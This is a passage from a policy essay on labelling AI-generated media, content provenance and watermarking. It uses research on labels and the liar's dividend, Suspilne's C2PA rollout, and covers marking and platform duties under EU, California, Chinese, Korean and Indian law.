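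Labels that disclose AI have a similar drawback. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claim that came with the image, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. The images were all misleading, so the experiments don't show how much the same label would harm an honest illustration.

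Labels can also change what people think of unlabelled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings on false headlines. In an experiment with 5,271 people, false headlines without a warning seemed more accurate when other headlines had one. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in decisions about sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect reversed slightly. The same reasoning applies to videos. If people think somebody has checked everything, they will take a missing warning as approval.

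On most platforms, the absence of a label should reassure viewers very little. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are fake and the platform labels 33 of them, about the rate that researchers found among deepfakes they identified by hand in September 2026. Of the 967 posts without a label, 67 are fake, so the absence of a label lowers the chance that a post is fake only from 10% to about 7%.

The BBC has more encouraging results for labels on genuine media. About 80% of the people in its research found content more useful with provenance data, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* (2025), an account of a conference session. Trust rose most among people who didn't regularly use the BBC's website. Amy Mitchell, a researcher who attended, pointed out that people can be interested in such features without changing what they read or watch.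 The result also comes from an organisation that helped create the standard. The evidence would be stronger if viewers had trusted accurate items more and inaccurate ones less, because a mark that raises trust regardless of accuracy would also have raised trust in the BBC's misleading Haiti video.

Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) argue in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem* that belief also depends on emotion, temperament and the reputation of the outlet. They cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which a record-low 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. Proof that a broadcaster made a video will not persuade a viewer who thinks the broadcaster lies.

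For the minister's clip, a label describing what the editor found would be better than "authentic" or "fake". It could read, "This is part of yesterday's speech in parliament. The words 'My opponents claim that' are missing from the start." A link to the full recording would let viewers check this.

### Does crying "fake" work?

Politicians can also use doubts about media to dismiss genuine evidence. A minister who did announce an unpopular closure might find it easier to call the recording a deepfake than to defend the decision. Researchers call the benefit from such a denial the liar's dividend.

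In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. False claims of misinformation increased support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. The claims worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video.

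That is good evidence that such denials can help the people who make them, and it suggests that people still gave video special weight. Video may lose that weight. The experiments came before realistic AI video was widely available, and a denial becomes more plausible as viewers see more convincing fakes. The experiments also measured a single survey response, but real coverage can last weeks, during which journalists can produce more evidence or allies can repeat the denial.

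Young and colleagues say that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real file is fake. This seems too strong, because independent recordings from several broadcasters would also make such a claim hard to sustain, even if none were signed. Signatures matter more when only one person filmed the event, and they help most if that person signed the file before anyone disputed it.

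### Suspilne's newsroom

In 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, launched a test version of a system that attaches Content Credentials to its photos (CEETV, *Suspilne launches beta version of C2PA content authenticity verification technology*, 9 July 2026). Visitors to its website can click a "cr" mark on a photo to see its publisher and editing history. Suspilne plans to add audio and video later.

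Suspilne's main reason is that Russia's invasion has made synthetic images and manipulated content more common, and it wants audiences to be able to tell its own material from them. Manipulated content isn't always made with AI. At the conference session that Digital Watch describes, a BBC engineer showed fake BBC reports made by adding the corporation's logo and graphics to real footage and changing the message. A detector that looks for synthetic pixels would miss these, but a missing signature could show that the BBC hadn't published them in that form, provided that viewers expected one.

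Kyrylo Iesin, who leads Suspilne's digital product development, gave another reason at the same session. Services such as Google Discover select what people see but have few signals for recognising trustworthy material, and provenance could become one. That would help Suspilne reach more people but would disadvantage outlets that can't afford to sign their material.

Other broadcasters depend on Suspilne's footage too. EBU's *Suspilne at Four Years of War* (2026) reports that Suspilne's contributions to the Eurovision News Exchange, through which public broadcasters share material, were more than three and a half times as large in 2025 as in 2022. A foreign newsroom that receives a signed file directly can check it before broadcast. This use may be more dependable than the mark on the website, because the file doesn't pass through a social media platform that could strip its manifest.

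The project is small and has needed outside help. The BBC's international charity, BBC Media Action, paid for two cameras that support C2PA and for services to transfer and process the photos securely. The issuer SSL.com provided free certificates for the C2PA manifest and for a separate assertion that identifies Suspilne as the publisher. CEETV's *BBC* (2026) adds that the British foreign ministry supported the funding, and that in late July the project was still testing whether users understood the information.

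One of Suspilne's developers hopes viewers will be able to tell whether they can trust an image without understanding cryptography. The mark can establish that Suspilne published a picture and, for photos from the two cameras, support the claim that a camera took it. But viewers still have to rely on the journalists' account of what the picture shows, especially when a soldier or resident took it on an ordinary phone.

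Even so, Suspilne's approach fits a wider change. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, which draws on an October summit in Tokyo, 小寺 (2026) writes that people once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that the task has become working out how to sign what is genuine. He lists practical steps for broadcasters, including measuring how many credentials survive their production process. Video will be harder for Suspilne. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but specialised news-editing programs don't, so footage signed in the camera can lose its signature before broadcast.

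## What laws require, and what they assume about detection

Suspilne signs its photos by choice, but laws in the European Union and California have required AI companies to mark synthetic media since August 2026. China, Korea and India have similar rules, and some laws also impose duties on platforms and camera makers. None of these laws requires anyone to establish that a recording is authentic. The minister's clip with its opening words cut off falls outside nearly all of them because nobody used AI to make it.

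| Law | AI companies | Platforms | Camera and phone makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Machine-readable marks, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones | No duty to keep or show marks | No duty |
| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks, optional visible labels and a checking tool, since 2 August 2026 | Find, keep and show provenance data, from 1 January 2027 | Offer provenance data on new products, from 1 January 2028 |
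| China's labelling rules | Visible and hidden labels, since September 2025 | Read hidden labels and look for traces of AI, since September 2025 | No duty |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Notices that AI made the content, since January 2026 | No comparable duty | No duty |
| India's IT rules | Labels and embedded metadata, since February 2026 | Ask uploaders whether media is synthetic and verify the answers, since February 2026 | No duty |

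### What the EU requires of AI companies

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that offer systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

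Shortly before the duty took effect, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, as the law firm Cobalt explains. The day before that deadline, Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to mark everything they produce. Companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, although the Commission recommends it where feasible.

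Article 50(4) requires "deployers" to put a visible label on deepfakes and some published text. Headlines such as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) can wrongly suggest that every synthetic picture now needs one. The labelling duty is separate from the duty to mark files, and the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If an anonymous hobbyist generates a video of the minister announcing a hospital closure, the company behind the generator must mark the file, but the hobbyist may have no duty under Article 50 to label the post.

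Article 50 doesn't specify which marks to use, but the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) does so for companies that choose to sign it. Since no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements, signatories normally have to add both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output, but these aren't sufficient on their own. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

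One exception weakens the first layer. Signatories must protect their signing keys unless the setting makes that impossible, for example when a generator runs on the user's own computer. Anyone who extracts such a key could sign a genuine photo as AI-generated, and the signature would be mathematically valid.

The Code also requires signatories to provide a tool that reads their marks. It must be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the tool is expensive to run. Journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get unlimited free access. The tool must delete uploaded files immediately after checking them and must show whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, it must provide a signed copy of the result with a hash of the file and a timestamp, so that an editor can later prove what result the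 tool gave for a clip.

A checker may currently have to try one company's tool after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. They can support a common method for sending queries to the right tool, build a shared tool, add a "signpost" to each file (a publicly readable mark that identifies the tool to use), or adopt another solution that works equally well. A signpost must not weaken the file's other watermarks.

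On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for AI companies. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes the open FLUX generators. The list has no entry for Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney or Luma, whose files in the September platform audit had only a visible watermark. Companies can legally decline to sign, but according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), they must then show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more questions from regulators.

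Which regulator asks those questions depends on the product. Under the amended AI Act text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems built into the largest platforms. National authorities supervise most of the others, such as a small company's image tool that runs on another company's model.

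### Can a mark be permanent?

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to put a hidden disclosure in synthetic images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one. The duties don't extend to text, according to LexBlog. The hidden disclosure includes the company's name, the system's version and the creation date. Both disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible.

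Young and colleagues at Microsoft object that no such mark exists, because skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks. The impossibility theorem described earlier supports their objection, if its assumptions hold.

The words "to the extent technically feasible" keep the law from requiring the impossible but leave its meaning unclear. A teenager with a free app may be unable to remove a watermark that a researcher could remove in ten minutes, and the phrase doesn't specify which of them the watermark must withstand. On a lenient reading, a company complies if it uses one of the better watermarks available. That would be a sensible rule, but calling such a watermark "permanent" is misleading, and people who hear the word may conclude that a file without a mark can't be synthetic.

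The EU's Code is more practical here because it lists the ordinary handling that marks should survive, including compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Companies must also test their marks against plausible attempts to remove, copy or alter them. The Code calls for low error rates without specifying a number, and companies test against their own benchmarks until common ones exist.

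Suppose one company's tool reads 95% of its marks after a screenshot and wrongly finds a mark in one unmarked picture in a million. A second company's tool reads 99% but wrongly finds a mark in one unmarked picture in a thousand. The second company can advertise better robustness, but in a billion unmarked pictures its tool would make a million false identifications, compared with a thousand for the first. Regulators will need both the detection rate and the false-identification rate, measured the same way for each company, to judge whether either complies.

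The permanence of marks may not be the most urgent problem. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptive synthetic clips, 700 of them from generators that add marks. If 80% of the marks survive and platforms label 60% of the clips that still have them, viewers see labels on 336 clips. The 60% is close to the labeling rate in the September audit for files that nobody had tampered with.

| Change | Clips with a label |
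|---|---|
| None | 336 |
| Every mark survives | 420 |
| Platforms label every clip whose mark survives | 560 |
| Both | 700 |

On these assumptions, better behaviour by platforms helps more than a perfect watermark would. Neither affects the 300 clips from generators that add no marks. From January 2027, California prohibits websites that host generators from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required disclosures. This addresses some of those clips, but people who already have a copy of such a generator can keep using it.

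### Platforms that must keep and show provenance

The EU's Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to reduce systemic risks, including those from deceptive AI content. The Commission's election guidance under that law identifies provenance as a key measure, according to Young and colleagues.

California goes further. From 1 January 2027, AB 853, which amended its act, requires large platforms to check whether files carry provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep that data where technically feasible, tell users when it reliably indicates that AI or a camera produced the file, and let users inspect the data. According to Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, the rules cover social media, mass messaging services and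 search engines, and platforms must name the AI system or device.

These duties could greatly reduce the stripping of provenance data that audits have found, but keeping the original data isn't always enough. A platform that compressed the minister's photo and kept only the original manifest would comply with the law, read literally, but the genuine photo would still fail validation. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding new manifests when they change files after upload.

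The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If courts treated a platform's failure to read provenance data as one violation a day, a year of violations would cost about $1.8 million, which is little for a company the size of Meta. If they counted each affected file as a separate violation, the penalty would be far larger.

An early version of the bill, described by the California Assembly, would have required platforms to retain any available provenance data and device manufacturers to give other companies' apps access to secure, hardware-based provenance capture. That access could have helped independent camera apps such as ProofMode, which depend on the phone's maker for secure keys. Amendments on 5 September 2025 added exemptions and removed several requirements for platforms and device makers, according to the final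 Senate analysis, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025).

Manufacturers must still offer users the option of including provenance data in what they record. This requirement applies to devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028, so cameras and phones that people already own are unaffected. Unsigned genuine photos will therefore remain common for years after the duty begins.

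### A duty to show metadata that anyone can edit

Microsoft's most specific objection to California's law is to the phrase "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". C2PA's standard presumably qualifies, but so might Exif and IPTC metadata, which anyone can edit. Young and colleagues fear that platforms will show people manipulated information, and that the law's camera requirement will increase the amount of insecure data.

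A forger could easily exploit this by generating a picture of the minister and typing yesterday's date and the name of a well-known camera into the Exif fields. If a platform then displays "Captured with a camera" beneath the picture, the law has made the forgery more credible.

The law contains a partial safeguard, because platforms only have to tell users about provenance data that "reliably indicates" how a file was made. A platform could argue that unsigned metadata never does. But the duties to detect and keep data, and to let users inspect what is available, have no such limit. A cautious platform may show everything to avoid a penalty.

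Hiding all unsigned metadata would also have a drawback. According to AI Frontiers, the EU and California rules rely heavily on one field, which states whether a file came from a camera, an AI generator or both. If platforms ignored this field whenever it was unsigned, as it is in Meta AI's pictures, they would miss synthetic pictures that their makers had honestly disclosed.

A better rule would treat "made with AI" and "captured with a camera" differently. A platform can usually act on an unsigned "made with AI" statement, as long as it labels the statement as unsigned, because somebody may have added it to discredit a genuine photo. Forgers have an obvious reason to add "captured with a camera", so a platform should require a valid signature before showing that statement.

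The EU's Code avoids most of this problem by requiring the metadata layer to be signed. IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata, although the Code doesn't name it.

### Platforms that must check what users declare

Synthetic media may carry no marks, so China and India also require platforms to look for it themselves. China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" required labels and stored logs, and prohibited people from removing the labels. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes a later mandatory standard that separates explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit ones in metadata or watermarks.

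Under labelling measures in force since 1 September 2025, Chinese platforms sort uploads into three levels. If a file's metadata identifies it as synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic. If the metadata doesn't, but the uploader declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If neither the metadata nor the uploader identifies the file as synthetic, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it can mark the file as suspected synthetic.

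Korea's law is simpler. With some exceptions, it requires generative AI products to indicate that their output is AI-generated, with a clear notice when people could mistake it for reality. It doesn't require platforms to investigate what users upload.

India requires large social media platforms to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and to verify the answers by technical means. The 2025 draft that Young and colleagues summarise also called for a label or identifier covering 10% of an image's area or a recording's length. The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, dropped the 10% figure but kept the duty to verify.

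If an uploader answers "yes", the platform can simply add the label. A false "no" is easy to expose if the file still has a readable mark. But if the uploader answers "no" and the platform finds no mark, only a detector or a comparison with other material can test the answer, and most uploads have no known original to compare them with.

In the earlier example, only about 10% of the detector's alarms were correct once the platform had set aside the labelled files. If it set aside the same number of declared files instead, about nine in ten of the people the detector contradicted would have told the truth. The platform could raise the detector's threshold so that it wrongly contradicts fewer people, but the platform would then accept more false declarations.

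Without a reliable detector, a platform can check declarations but can't verify them in the ordinary sense. The duty may still be useful, because asking reminds honest users to disclose, and a false answer gives the platform a clear reason to remove a post if evidence turns up later. The danger is in treating a conflicting detector result as proof that the uploader lied. China's "suspected" level conveys the uncertainty more clearly, although a politician could still point to such a label to dismiss genuine footage.

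European experts have declined to rely on detectors in this way. Bontcheva and colleagues state that forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI without relying on a mark, was not mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. Signatories may offer it as an extra, and may limit the results to verified experts. That judgment concerns how AI companies make their own output detectable. This should be easier than the task India gives social media platforms, which have to recognise the output of every generator in use, because a company knows its own generator and can produce unlimited examples from it.

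NIST, the US federal standards agency, deals separately with testing tools that read provenance data, automated detectors that judge content, and detection with human help. Lawmakers would do well to keep the same distinction. In California's law, "detect" means reading data attached to a file, while India's "verify" may require a judgment about the pixels. A platform with working software can read attached data nearly perfectly, but no software available today judges pixels well enough to justify accusing an individual user.

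### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of marking laws base their case on the value of recordings as evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) says that people could always manipulate recordings to some degree, but fakes used to be relatively easy to detect. Generative AI has made convincing fakes much cheaper and easier to produce. The European Commission also cites the risk of deception and manipulation to justify its rules.

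There are also practical reasons to require marking by law. A company that marks its output pays to do so, while the benefit goes mostly to people who see the files elsewhere, and customers who want unmarked pictures can go to a competitor. A legal duty removes the advantage of competitors that don't mark their output, at least among companies that regulators can reach. It also gives platforms more marks to read, and so more reason to build software that reads them.

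Under California's law, provenance data can show a viewer which phone recorded a video, if the data is sound, but it can't establish that the video shows what its caption claims. Some supporters promise more than this, including Consumer Reports, which says that the law makes clear when content is AI-generated, altered or authentic.

AI companies have given the EU's Code qualified support. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents signing as consistent with Google's work on C2PA and its SynthID watermark, on which it has partnered with companies including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Google has an interest in a duty to watermark, which should encourage other companies to adopt its technology. According to PPC Land, Google also warned about added regulatory complexity, and Meta said that a growing variety of labels could overwhelm people.

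In August 2026, the technology site Techdirt raised a related objection to labels on ordinary uses of AI. Young and colleagues point out that phone apps may retouch photos with AI without the user realising it. If such software put an AI label on 60% of genuine photos, then even if every fake had a label, labels would be only about 1.7 times as common on fakes as on genuine photos, and viewers would be right to ignore them.

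The AI Act addresses this by exempting systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material. Correcting the colour of the minister's photo should therefore need no mark, while adding a crowd of protesters clearly would. Removing a distracting banner falls between the two. The Code encourages companies to record what kind of edit their system made, which would let viewers tell a removed object from an invented scene. That detail would answer Techdirt's objection better than another general label, so it is a pity that the Code leaves it optional.

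Human rights groups are more worried about the personal data that provenance records can contain. Before the Code was final, WITNESS (2026) asked its drafters to limit this data to what is strictly necessary or what the user has chosen to include. It also wanted companies to be free to delete personal data when the person concerned asks them to or when the record doesn't need it.

The final Code partly addresses privacy. It says the richer metadata it encourages should leave out privacy-sensitive information, and it recommends a separate place for personal details that a user asks to include. However, its rule on preserving existing metadata has no explicit exception for personal information. Signatories must also forbid users from intentionally removing metadata marks, except for certain legitimate purposes such as security audits and research.

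This could cause trouble for the people WITNESS wants to protect. An activist might use an AI tool to blur the faces in a protest video, then strip all the metadata before publishing because that is the simplest way to make sure no name or location remains. Removing the AI mark along with the personal data might break the tool's terms of use. WITNESS's proposed exception covered only personal information and left the rest of the record in place, so including it would have weakened the Code very little.

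Golaszewski and colleagues object more fundamentally that it is too early to rely on C2PA. The Code accepts alternatives if a company can prove that they work at least as well, but few companies will want to build one and defend it before regulators. In practice, European law is pushing companies towards a standard whose validators can return contradictory results and don't have to check for revoked certificates. Young and colleagues also want caution, but they would have laws require methods that are ready for use and raise expectations as the technology improves.

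C2PA's flaws are more dangerous when a record says that a camera took the picture than when it says that AI made it. Someone who wants a synthetic picture to pass as real has a reason to forge a camera record. They gain nothing by forging a record that says AI made the picture, and will try to remove that record instead. Better certificates wouldn't prevent the removal, which is why the Code adds a watermark. The warning by Golaszewski and colleagues is therefore a stronger argument against California's coming duties, which include showing users which device captured a file, than against the EU's present ones.
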